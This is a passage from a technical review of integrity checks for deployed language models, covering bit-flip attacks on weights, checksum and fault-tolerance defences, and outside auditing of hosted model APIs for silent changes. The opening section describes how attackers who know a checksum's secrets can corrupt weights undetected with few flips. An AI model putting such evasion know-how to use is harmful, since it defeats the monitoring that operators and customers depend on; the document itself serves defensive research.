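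### When the attacker knows about the check

Most of these checks depend on secrets kept from the attacker. In RADAR, these are the key and the way the weights are grouped. In HASHTAG, the secret is the order in which the weights are hashed. Li and colleagues tested RADAR against an attacker who knew it used a checksum but didn't know its secrets. When the attacker doubled the number of bit flips to hide the damage, detection changed little as long as RADAR spread the weights across groups. An attacker who avoided the top bits needed about 30 flips in ResNet-20 to do the damage that ten would otherwise do.

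RADAR gives much less protection once the attacker knows its secrets. *Rotated Robustness* identifies a single bit flip in Llama 2 7B that raises its perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800. An attacker with full knowledge of RADAR could cause the same collapse undetected with two flips. Even without that knowledge, an attacker who repeated the search for harmful bits on the protected models made all eight tested language models collapse within 100 flips, compared with between 2 and 18 for the unprotected models.

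The defence in *Rotated Robustness* mixes the model's weights and internal signals so that no single weight has an extreme effect. With this defence, it took 12,197 bit flips to reproduce the damage that one flip had caused in Llama 2 7B. That count applies only to recreating that particular fault, so a different attack might need fewer flips. The mixing made each output step between 0.5% and 9.8% slower in the four models timed. Unlike a checksum, it doesn't warn the operator that someone has changed the weights.

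Protecting only the most sensitive weights leaves the attacker free to target others. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* accounts for this by repeating the search for harmful bits after excluding the protected weights. Protecting 3.1% to 5.3% of the weights increased the number of flips the tested attack needed. With BitShield, the success rate of attacks on the weights rose to 15.29% when attackers trying to evade it could avoid up to 90% of the bits that most affected its behaviour check.

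In all these tests, the attacker can only flip bits. An intruder who controls the serving program can turn the check off, so the operator also needs to compare the weights somewhere the intruder cannot reach, such as on a separate machine that keeps its own reference values.

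## Algorithm-based fault tolerance: checking each matrix multiplication

A checksum over stored weights, such as RADAR's, requires an extra read of the weights and can't show whether the chip multiplied them correctly. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks the multiplication by comparing two sums that must agree if the result is right. Matrix multiplications make up most of a language model's work, so checking them covers most of the arithmetic that a faulty chip could get wrong. Whether ABFT also detects changed weights depends on when the program computes the sums.

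### The identity behind the check

*Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) introduced algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) for machines that split one calculation among many processors. Engineers could already protect such machines by running several copies of the hardware and comparing the results, but this required at least twice as much hardware. ABFT needs only a few extra sums, which people had long used to check desk calculations.

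A layer of a neural network multiplies an input *x*, which is a list of numbers, by a weight matrix *W*. The program can add up the entries of the output, or it can first add up each row of *W* and then multiply *x* by those row sums. Both routes give the same total:

sum of the entries of *xW* = *x* · (row sums of *W*)

Suppose *x* is (1, 2) and *W* has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 4). The output *xW* is (1×3 + 2×2, 1×1 + 2×4), or (7, 9), which sums to 16. The row sums of *W* are 4 and 6, and 1×4 + 2×6 is also 16. If a faulty multiplier turns the 9 into 11, the output sums to 18 instead of 16, and the check detects the error.

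A second set of sums can locate the error, but only if a single entry is wrong. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a common version in which the first column counts once, the second twice, and so on. In the example, the weighted row sums are 3 + 2×1 = 5 and 2 + 2×4 = 10, so the weighted total should be 1×5 + 2×10 = 25. The faulty output (7, 11) gives 7 + 2×11 = 29, which is 4 too high, while the plain total is 2 too high. Dividing 4 by 2 gives 2, so the second entry is wrong, and subtracting the plain total's excess of 2 from that entry restores the 9.

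Huang and Abraham assumed that at most one processor fails at a time, and relied on error-correcting codes to handle memory errors. Most later ABFT research also covers only arithmetic errors, so it provides little information about damaged weights.

### Saved sums and recomputed sums

Suppose a bit flip in memory changes the 4 in *W* to 12 before the multiplication. The output becomes (7, 25), which sums to 32. If the program saved the row sums before the flip, it compares 32 with the expected sum of 16 and raises an alarm. If it recomputes the row sums from the weights in memory, it gets 4 and 14, so the expected sum is 1×4 + 2×14 = 32. The program raises no alarm because the chip multiplied the corrupted weights correctly.

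| Fault | Output | Sum of output | Total from saved row sums | Total from recomputed row sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 9) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Multiplier turns 9 into 11 | (7, 11) | 18 | 16 (alarm) | 16 (alarm) |
| Weight changes from 4 to 12 | (7, 25) | 32 | 16 (alarm) | 32 (no alarm) |

A third version adds up the inputs instead of the weights. When the program processes several tokens together, it can sum their inputs, multiply the total by *W* and compare the result with the sum of the outputs. Both sides of the comparison use the weights in memory, so this version can't detect changed weights either. The selective checksum that Huang and colleagues tested on language models works this way.

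Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) chose saved sums partly for this reason. Their paper, *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2021), points out that weights stay in memory much longer than inputs and are therefore more likely to suffer a memory error. Global ABFT, a method of checking GPU computations described in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021), also computes the weights' sums once, before deployment.

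Saving the sums also reduces the arithmetic. Multiplying *m* inputs by a matrix with *k* rows and *n* columns takes 2*mkn* operations. As a share of that, Li and colleagues put the cost of the check at

1/(2*m*) + 1/*n* + 1/(2*k*)

The check adds up the rows of *W*, multiplies the inputs by the row sums, and adds up the outputs. With a single input and a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, adding up the rows takes 50% as many operations as the matrix multiplication itself, and the other two steps together take less than 0.04%. If the row sums are saved, later checks can skip the first step.

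Saved sums miss changes that cancel out within a row. If the second row of *W* changes from (2, 4) to (10, −4), its sum is still 6 and the output, now (23, −7), still adds up to 16. The position-weighted sums would catch this change, but an attacker who knows about both sums could choose changes that cancel in each. The saved sums also need protection. A matrix with 4,096 weights per row has only one saved sum per row, so it's practical to keep a spare copy of the sums elsewhere and compare the two.

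The check also depends on the input. A damaged weight shifts the total by the size of the change times the input it multiplies, which in the example is 8 × 2 = 16. If that input is zero, the totals agree, but the damage doesn't affect the output either. ABFT with saved sums therefore detects damage only when the model uses the damaged weight, whereas a hash detects it at the next scheduled check. The second set of sums can correct an output, but the wrong weight stays in memory and will spoil later outputs until the operator reloads the correct value.

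### Exact checks on integer weights

Li and colleagues designed their check for recommendation models, which choose what to show a user. The models' matrices hold 8-bit integers, and integer sums are exact, so any mismatch indicates an error.

A row sum doesn't fit in eight bits, and calculating with longer numbers would slow the check, so the program keeps only the remainder after dividing each sum by 127. A bit flip changes an integer weight by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 127. The check can therefore miss the flip only when the input that multiplies the weight is a multiple of 127. Three of the 256 possible inputs are multiples of 127 (0, 127 and 254), so if inputs were evenly spread, the check would miss at most 1.2% of flips.

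In the experiments, the check missed more errors than that. The team flipped a random bit in the weights 2,800 times, after computing the sums, and the check caught 2,663 of the flips (95.1%). It caught all 2,800 flips in the results of the multiplication and raised no false alarms in 2,800 clean runs. The team tested 28 matrix shapes common in recommendation models. The check added less than 20% to the running time for all of them and less than 10% for 17. Most of these experiments used small batches of inputs, for which the multiplication is short and the check's fixed overhead is a larger share of the running time.

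The same models also contain large lookup tables, whose rows the program multiplies by floating-point scales and then adds together. The check on these sums had to allow for rounding, which made it much less reliable. It caught 199 of 200 flips in the upper four bits of a table entry but only 94 of 200 in the lower four. It also raised false alarms in 38 of 400 clean runs (nearly 10%), too many for a busy service to investigate.

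### Rounding and the alarm threshold

The two totals rarely match exactly in floating-point arithmetic, because they are rounded at different points. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 if you add from the left, but 101 if you add the two small numbers first. An ABFT program therefore raises an alarm only when the totals differ by more than a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Huang and Abraham warned of these false alarms in 1984, and argued that an alarm over a large rounding error is often better than an inaccurate result.

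The classical threshold comes from a mathematical limit on rounding errors and is proportional to *Ku*, where *K* is the number of products in each output and *u* is the relative rounding error of the number format. The limit holds only if *Ku* is at most 0.01. With 4,096 products, *Ku* is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers, but about 4 for FP16 and 32 for bfloat16. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the check raised several false alarms in bfloat16 on healthy machines, so the researchers ran their ABFT tests in 32-bit arithmetic.

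The threshold can also be set by measuring how far the totals differ on healthy hardware. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, did this in bfloat16 on one NVIDIA T4 GPU, using matrices of 4,096 rows and columns filled with random numbers between −1 and 1. Khosla collected about 80 million differences, fitted a curve to the largest ones, and extended it to find a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. Testing that rate directly would have taken far too long, so the estimate depends on the curve being accurate well beyond the measured data.

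He then flipped random bits in the results. Each figure in the table is the share of 200 trials in which the check raised an alarm.

| Bits flipped in the output | One flip | Two flips | Four flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% | 89.5% | 98% |
| Sign bit | 78% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Upper four fraction bits | 5% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Lower three fraction bits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

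The figure for single flips in any exponent bit is 76%, below the 90% target Khosla set before he began.

The size of the numbers explains most of this. A typical output in these tests is about 21 in magnitude. On clean runs, the two totals for a row of outputs usually differ by about 1.5, and the threshold is about 13. Flipping an output's sign changes it by twice its value, so the check catches the flip if the output's magnitude is above about 6.6, as roughly three-quarters are. A flip in the lowest fraction bits changes an output by at most 3%, or about 0.6 for a typical output, which is far below the threshold.

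With the same threshold, a check against saved row sums would miss many damaged weights. No input in these tests is larger than 1, so a single weight would have to change by roughly 13 to trigger an alarm, even though all the weights lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the top exponent bit of a bfloat16 weight usually changes it by far more than that, but most other flips would go undetected. In integer arithmetic, the check can detect a change of 1.

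It's harder to predict whether ABFT would catch a knowledge edit, which makes small changes to many weights at once. A ROME edit shifts the layer's output mainly when the question is about the edited fact, so a check with saved sums might raise an alarm only on such questions. Experiments on ABFT have used bit flips and faulty chips, so they don't show how often it would detect these edits.

A rate of one false alarm per million multiplications is tolerable. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each, so processing a prompt takes 224 of these multiplications. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, that rate would produce about one false alarm every 4,500 prompts. Repeating the multiplication on the same GPU might not show whether an alarm is false, because a healthy GPU can round the same way each time. Hashing the layer's weights would show whether they had changed.

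Khosla warns that his threshold applies only to the hardware and kind of data he tested. Gao and colleagues instead compute a new threshold for each multiplication from the numbers in it. If the entries of both matrices average zero, their formula reduces to

*T* = 2.5 × *e* × √*n* × *σ*ₓ × √(*σ*₁² + … + *σ*ₖ²)

Here *σ*ₓ is the standard deviation of the input's entries, *σ*₁ to *σ*ₖ are the standard deviations of the rows of *W*, and *n* is the number of columns. The factor *e* is the relative rounding error, which the operator measures once for each type of chip. To save time, the program uses an upper limit for each standard deviation instead of calculating it. The limit follows from the fact that the square of a standard deviation can't exceed (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum).

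This method raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each setting, or on 111 weight matrices from the language model LLaMA-7B. But zero in 100,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times Khosla's target. The threshold is also loose. In bfloat16, it was 48 to 158 times the actual difference between the totals, and the gap widened as the matrices grew. On matrices of moderate size, the check caught nearly all flips in the upper five exponent bits but at most a fifth of flips in the lowest exponent bit.

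A program can use a much lower threshold if it checks the result before rounding. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits, and round to 16 bits only when they write the result to memory. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking before this rounding allows a threshold about 1,000 times lower. In a setting like Khosla's, the threshold would fall from about 13 to roughly 0.01, low enough to catch many changes to ordinary weights. Developers have to build this check into the GPU program that does the multiplication, which is more work than adding a check afterwards.

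Khosla's first version summed each output matrix and compared only that total. It caught only 45% of exponent flips and none of the 1,800 flips in sign and fraction bits. Comparing a total for each row fixed much of this. His analysis also missed some of the worst errors at first, because a flipped exponent can make the difference infinite or "not a number" (NaN), and comparing NaN with a threshold always returns false. The program has to test for such values separately.

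### Arithmetic or memory traffic as the bottleneck

The time that ABFT adds depends on whether memory traffic or arithmetic limits the GPU's speed. Kosaian and Rashmi compare a calculation's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory, with the ratio the chip can sustain. The T4 can do 65 trillion 16-bit operations and move 320 billion bytes a second, or about 203 operations per byte. Memory traffic is the limit below that intensity, leaving the arithmetic units partly idle, and arithmetic is the limit above it.

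Either memory bandwidth or arithmetic can limit a language model's speed. To generate one token for one user, the GPU uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. At that rate, the arithmetic units of a T4 would be idle more than 99% of the time. When the GPU multiplies a 2,000-token prompt by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it does about 1,000 operations per byte. Extra arithmetic therefore adds little time while the model writes an answer and more while it reads a prompt. The reverse is true of extra memory traffic.

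Kosaian and Rashmi built a second version of ABFT, called thread-level ABFT, to use the idle arithmetic units. Each of the GPU's many small threads checks its own piece of the multiplication, using numbers it has already loaded. This method requires more arithmetic than global ABFT but reads nothing extra from memory. Before deployment, the program times both versions on every layer and keeps the faster one.

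The tests used image and recommendation networks in FP16. For a small network that analyses video, the added time fell from 17% with global ABFT to 4.6% when each layer used the faster method. For Wide-ResNet-50, a larger image classifier whose layers mostly have high intensity, it fell from 5.3% to 3.5%. Global ABFT's added time was up to 6.5 times that of thread-level ABFT on small square matrices, while thread-level ABFT's was up to 14 times that of global ABFT on large ones.

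But thread-level ABFT recomputes the weights' sums from the weights in memory, to avoid loading saved ones. Choosing the faster version for each layer therefore leaves changed weights undetected in the low-intensity layers, which use thread-level ABFT. Kosaian and Rashmi accept this because they assume that ECC protects the memory. An operator who doesn't trust the memory, for example because of Rowhammer, would have to use saved sums for every layer.

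Saved sums needn't slow a language model much. A matrix of 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 row sums, so loading the sums adds about 0.02% to the data read from memory if each takes as much space as a weight. Li and colleagues store the sums as an extra column of the weight matrix, so the same multiplication produces both the output and the expected total. The GPU reads the weights only once, which avoids the second reading that made RADAR so slow during text generation.

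### ABFT inside attention

The attention part of a layer involves six matrix multiplications. Four use stored weights, and the other two combine results the model has just computed. One of these two compares every token with every other to produce a table of scores, and the other uses the scores to mix information from the tokens. The matrices in these two multiplications are new for every request, so there are no saved sums to compare them with, and ABFT can check only the arithmetic.

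In *ATTNChecker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a check for attention calculations during training. They put infinite, "not a number" and extremely large values into the attention calculations of four small language models. A single infinite value in one of the first matrices usually made the model untrainable, while an extremely large one did so in 1% to 54% of trials, depending on the model and the matrix.

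Such values also defeat the usual method of finding the error, since dividing infinity by infinity gives no position. Errors also spread. One wrong number in the matrix of keys, which the model compares with each token's query, spoils a whole column of scores and then everything computed from them. ATTNChecker handles extreme values separately and checks after each group of operations, before the damage has spread too far to repair. It detected and corrected all the extreme errors in the tests. Correcting an error this way was up to 49 times faster than returning to a saved checkpoint. The tests didn't cover moderate errors, which are harder to detect. Liang and colleagues cite earlier studies finding that moderate errors usually do little harm in training.

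Another difficulty is that FlashAttention, a widely used fast attention method, processes the table of scores in small pieces and never writes the whole table to memory. Checking each multiplication separately requires writing out and rereading that table, which has a million entries for 1,000 tokens and 100 million for 10,000. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by putting the calculation and its checks into a single GPU program, which ran 3.69 to 7.56 times as fast as checking separately.

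Between the two multiplications, attention applies softmax, which turns scores into proportions that add up to one. Softmax isn't linear, so the sum of its outputs doesn't follow from the sum of its inputs in the way ABFT needs. Dai and colleagues reuse the checksums from the first multiplication for part of this step and check that other values fall within a plausible range. A range check is weaker than an equality check because it misses any wrong value inside the range. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) derives a checksum for attention's final output by treating the proportions from softmax as the first matrix in an ordinary multiplication. Hardware built for FlashAttention can compute this checksum during the calculation with little overhead.

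### ABFT and a cheaper check on language models

In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared ABFT with a simpler check on four language models with seven or eight billion weights. They used Gao and colleagues' thresholds, left the multiplications inside attention unprotected, and flipped between 1 and 256 bits in the output of a random layer.

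The simpler check uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, and no output can be larger than the length of the input times the length of the matching column of weights. In the earlier example, the input (1, 2) has length √5 and the second column, (1, 4), has length √17. The limit is therefore about 9.2, and the correct output of 9 passes. The output of 25 from the damaged weight fails if the program saved the column's length in advance. If the program recomputes the length from the damaged column, the limit rises to about 26.9 and the wrong output passes, so the choice between saved and recomputed values matters here as it does for ABFT.

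In the four models, checking outputs against this limit took less computation than ABFT and kept 99% of its ability to detect faults, even though the limit should be a much cruder test. If the 4 in the example changes to 3, the output falls from 9 to 7 and stays under the limit, while the row sums reveal the error. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that ABFT's thresholds may be about as loose as the limit, which fits the large margins that Gao and colleagues measured in bfloat16. Neither check raised a false alarm, but both mostly caught flips in exponent bits and missed errors in fraction bits, some of which changed the model's text.

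In the router of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, however, the lower-compute check had only 55% of ABFT's ability to detect errors. Even small errors in a router matter, so ABFT is the better choice there, and it should add little time because the router is a small part of the model.

Altenbernd and colleagues measured ABFT's speed on Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their version adds up the inputs, so when the GPU handles a single token, the check repeats the entire multiplication. It still added only 6% to 13% to the running time on average, probably because the GPU could do the repeated arithmetic while it waited for weights to load. With 64 requests at once, it added about as much time as the check that needs less computation, which stayed below 5%. These figures leave out the time to compute the thresholds, which the team measured only in an unoptimised program.

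| Method | Protected calculation | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8-bit multiplications in recommendation models | Under 20% |
| Liang and colleagues | Attention, as a share of training time | 7% on average |
| Dai and colleagues | Attention during inference | 13.9% on average |
| Gao and colleagues | Single multiplications on Huawei's Ascend 910B chip | 11.98% on average |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Layers with stored weights in Qwen2.5 models | 6% to 13%, without thresholds |

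One way to reduce the overhead is to protect fewer matrices. Huang and colleagues' selective checksum covers only those whose output is no longer than their input, such as the last matrix in each feed-forward part. Another is to ignore errors that don't matter. *ReaLM* (2025) does this for special-purpose chips that save power by running at a low voltage, which causes occasional errors. According to Khosla, its thresholds allow a model's perplexity to rise by 0.3 or its accuracy to fall by 0.5%, and the chip recomputes a result only when the errors exceed those thresholds. This improved energy efficiency by up to 35.83%. The method suits accidental errors, but a deliberate change to a few answers might hardly affect perplexity or accuracy.

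### Faulty machines and production use

Most of these detection rates come from experiments in which researchers flipped random bits. ABFT did much worse in a test on real faulty hardware. Khosla reports that *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* tested ABFT on 15 production machines known to be unhealthy, and it failed to flag the corruption on 14 of them. The paper attributes this to the errors being so small, compared with the numbers in the matrices, that they fell within the allowance for rounding. The test used 32-bit arithmetic, where the threshold is tightest. Random flips often hit an exponent bit and cause a huge error, so they probably make ABFT look better at finding defective chips than it is.

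There is even less evidence on damaged weights. Li and colleagues tested saved sums directly with 2,800 bit flips, but on 8-bit matrices from recommendation models. Khosla and Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits only in outputs. Their results show how large an error must be to raise an alarm, but not how often a damaged weight in a language model would cause an error that large.

No AI company appears to have reported using ABFT in a production service. Gao and colleagues say that production software for matrix multiplication on Ascend chips includes their method, but they don't name anyone who runs it. Li and colleagues listed deployment as future work in 2021. Meta and ByteDance have since described checks for their training clusters, but those checks repeat a calculation and compare the results instead of using ABFT. One practical obstacle, according to Huang and colleagues, is that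 engineers would have to write the code for the sums by hand in the many GPU programs that different models use.

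## Testing a hosted model from outside through its answers

The checks in the earlier sections need access to the model's files or to the machine that runs it. Customers of a hosted model have neither, and outside auditors usually don't either. They send requests through an API, an interface for other programs, and see only the answers. Testing these answers can still reveal a change, and can also help the company that runs the model, as three faults in Anthropic's service showed in 2025.

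### The faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report, one fault affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three causes:

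- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips caused errors while Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 generated text. It lasted up to nine days.
- A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for those chips, disrupted the selection of the most probable tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

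None of these faults altered the weights, so a hash of the weights would have matched on every server. But some answers contained odd characters or broken code, as they might have if the weights had been damaged.

Anthropic's internal checks initially missed the faults, and user complaints led the company to them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The symptoms differed between models and types of hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. A fault that affects few requests also has little effect on average scores. If accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on 16% of requests, a benchmark score would fall by only 1.6 points. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, noted that there seemed to be no unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time. A test of token selection alone might have exposed the compiler bug earlier. Anthropic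 has promised to run more sensitive evaluations in more places.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. They could confirm only one, a deliberate replacement. On 29 January, Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion, and recorded this in its public list of changes. The causes of the other seven changes remain uncertain.

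### Why honest servers give different answers

An outside test can't simply require identical answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always output the most probable token.

The cause is rounding. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. When the batch size changes, the GPU may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and very slightly shifts the scores of the possible next tokens. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can also affect which experts process a token.

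Different GPU models, software versions and ways of splitting a model across chips have similar effects. Special GPU programs can make the results independent of the batch size, but only on one type of hardware with one version of the software, and many providers use several types of hardware and software versions.

Quantization causes larger differences, and whether it counts as honest depends on what the provider has promised. A test is therefore useful only if its user has decided what range of variation to accept.

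### Comparing sampled answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a set of answers from the API with a set of answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the weights. A customer who has no copy can use answers from the same API at an earlier date instead.

The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If each word is one token, "the cat sat down" and "the cat ran off" match in two positions. The distance between the two sets is

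*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(API, API) − 2 × *S*(reference, API)

where *S* is the average similarity of two answers drawn from the sets in brackets. Suppose answers from the same set match in 2 positions on average, but answers from different sets match in only 1.5. Then *D* is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If both sets came from the same model, *D* should be close to zero.

To judge whether a distance is large, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random many times, and calculate *D* for each split. The test raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original distance. This limits false alarms to about 5%.

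Gao and colleagues tried the test on quantized models and on models that watermarked their text with a hidden statistical pattern. They used 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt, and up to 50 tokens per answer. The test detected the altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

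The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When the team audited commercial providers in the summer of 2024, they treated either format as acceptable and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. They also lowered the false-alarm limit to 1%. The test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

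The test is less reliable when only some answers change. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), if a provider substitutes another model for 20% of the answers, the test raises an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider. Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, so this test would probably have missed it. The same paper also reports large distances between the answers from copies of the same model on different serving software, which can cause false alarms.

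### Tracking token probabilities

An answer shows which tokens the model chose but not how probable the alternatives were. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These can reveal a small change in the model even when it still chooses the same tokens.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They repeat this ten times, average the log probability of each candidate token, and compare the averages with earlier ones. If one token's average moves from −0.70 to −0.75 and another's from −1.40 to −1.30, the average absolute difference is 0.075. They then randomly split the old and new replies to test whether ordinary fluctuations could explain the difference.

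The team tested this on 290 altered versions of five models with up to eight billion weights and measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly queries for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
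| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The cheapest schedule, one query an hour, delays detection because ten new replies take ten hours to collect. More frequent queries would still cost little.

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or the removal of about 0.1% of the weights. It was much worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which makes smaller changes. In one model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

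Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's. To allow for normal fluctuations, they reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. None of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes gave details. Without confirmed cases, they can't calculate a false-alarm rate for live services.

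Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities that the test needs. The test examines the probabilities before the server picks a token, so they may look normal if a fault affects only the picking, as Claude's compiler bug seems to have done.

#### Prompts on the border between two tokens

The same research group later developed B3IT, a method that detects small changes from the tokens alone. It uses prompts for which the two most probable tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, the server chooses the most probable token, but these prompts still produce both tokens across repeated runs because rounding sometimes changes which one ranks first. A slight change to the model can break the tie so that only one token appears, and B3IT detects this loss of variation.

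The tester finds such prompts by sending many random short prompts three times each and keeping those whose replies differ. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They recorded 50 replies to each chosen prompt, then ran the check by collecting three new replies to each of five prompts.

Several prompts are necessary to limit false alarms. If a model is equally likely to return either token, three replies will all be the same a quarter of the time even though nothing has changed. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about 0.1%. For the commercial endpoints, the team also required a change to last at least four days.

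B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 on an expanded set of altered models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. It reached 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. It costs more than tracking log probabilities but works with many APIs that don't return them.

### Recomputing answers on trusted hardware

An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can check a sample of the provider's answers by running them through that copy. This takes less time than generating the answers, because the auditor already has the full text and can process all its tokens at once.

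*CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) was an early attempt to check a model's answers without rerunning the model. It trained a small network to predict, from the input, a short code for the correct output, and modified the model to give several overlapping sets of results that had to agree. In tests on two small image classifiers, the AUC for detecting manipulated results was between 0.87 and 0.99. Later methods for language models recompute the answer and focus on distinguishing real changes from rounding differences.

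In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider's server saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer every 32 tokens. It saves the largest because rounding affects them less than small ones. Each set is packed into 258 bytes, so a 500-token answer needs about 4 KB. The auditor recomputes the values and accepts the answer if they are close enough to the saved ones.

For 16-bit floating-point values, the auditor allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ, along with small differences in the fractions. Across several GPU setups and software versions, honest runs had at most 28 different exponents. Adding an undisclosed instruction to the prompt, sometimes only four tokens long, changed at least 67 exponents. TOPLOC had no false alarms or missed changes in these tests. Recording the values took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking them took 81 milliseconds.

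These were fairly easy cases. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference. TOPLOC also doesn't check how the server chose the tokens. A provider could write the text with a cheaper model, run it through the correct one to produce the record, and pass the test.

#### Checking the choice of token

DiFR can also check how a server chooses each token. Many servers add a random number to each candidate token's score and pick the one with the highest total. The random numbers are determined by a starting value called a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them and should nearly always get the same token. In tests with the correct settings, more than 98% of tokens matched.

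When the tokens differ, Token-DiFR measures how far the provider's choice fell below the auditor's. Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.20 for "cat", 5.19 for "dog" and 2.00 for "car". If the provider returned "dog", the gap of 0.01 probably comes from rounding. If it returned "car", the gap is 3.20, which is suspicious. The test caps extreme gaps, then averages the results over many tokens.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares a compressed copy of the model's internal values. It needs far fewer tokens, but the provider has to record the values, and, like TOPLOC, it can't check the choice of token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, the table shows the smallest batch that separated changed from honest runs almost perfectly, with at most 1% false alarms.

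| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 100 tokens | Not detected |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not detected | Not detected |

Karvonen and colleagues allowed for honest variation by running the correct model on two GPU types, splitting it across chips in different ways, and treating all the results as acceptable. This range was too broad to reveal the temperature change. When the provider and auditor used matching hardware and software, Token-DiFR detected the change within a few thousand tokens. The team excluded one correct implementation from the range for this model because its gaps were as large as those from an 8-bit cache.

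Token-DiFR costs the provider nothing extra, and the auditor pays only for the rerun. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents.

The test doesn't need a seed at temperature zero, so customers can already use it on public models. The team checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three providers' answers differed more. For Cerebras and DeepInfra, an older prompt template probably explains much of the difference, so a large difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the weights are wrong.

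These recomputation methods need the weights, so only the company or an auditor it trusts can use them on a closed model such as Claude. For example, Anthropic could have tested directly for a fault in token selection by comparing answers from its TPU servers with a rerun on GPUs.

### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

A cryptographic proof can show that particular weights produced an answer, without the customer having to rerun the model. It works in three steps:

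1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them in the way a hash does.
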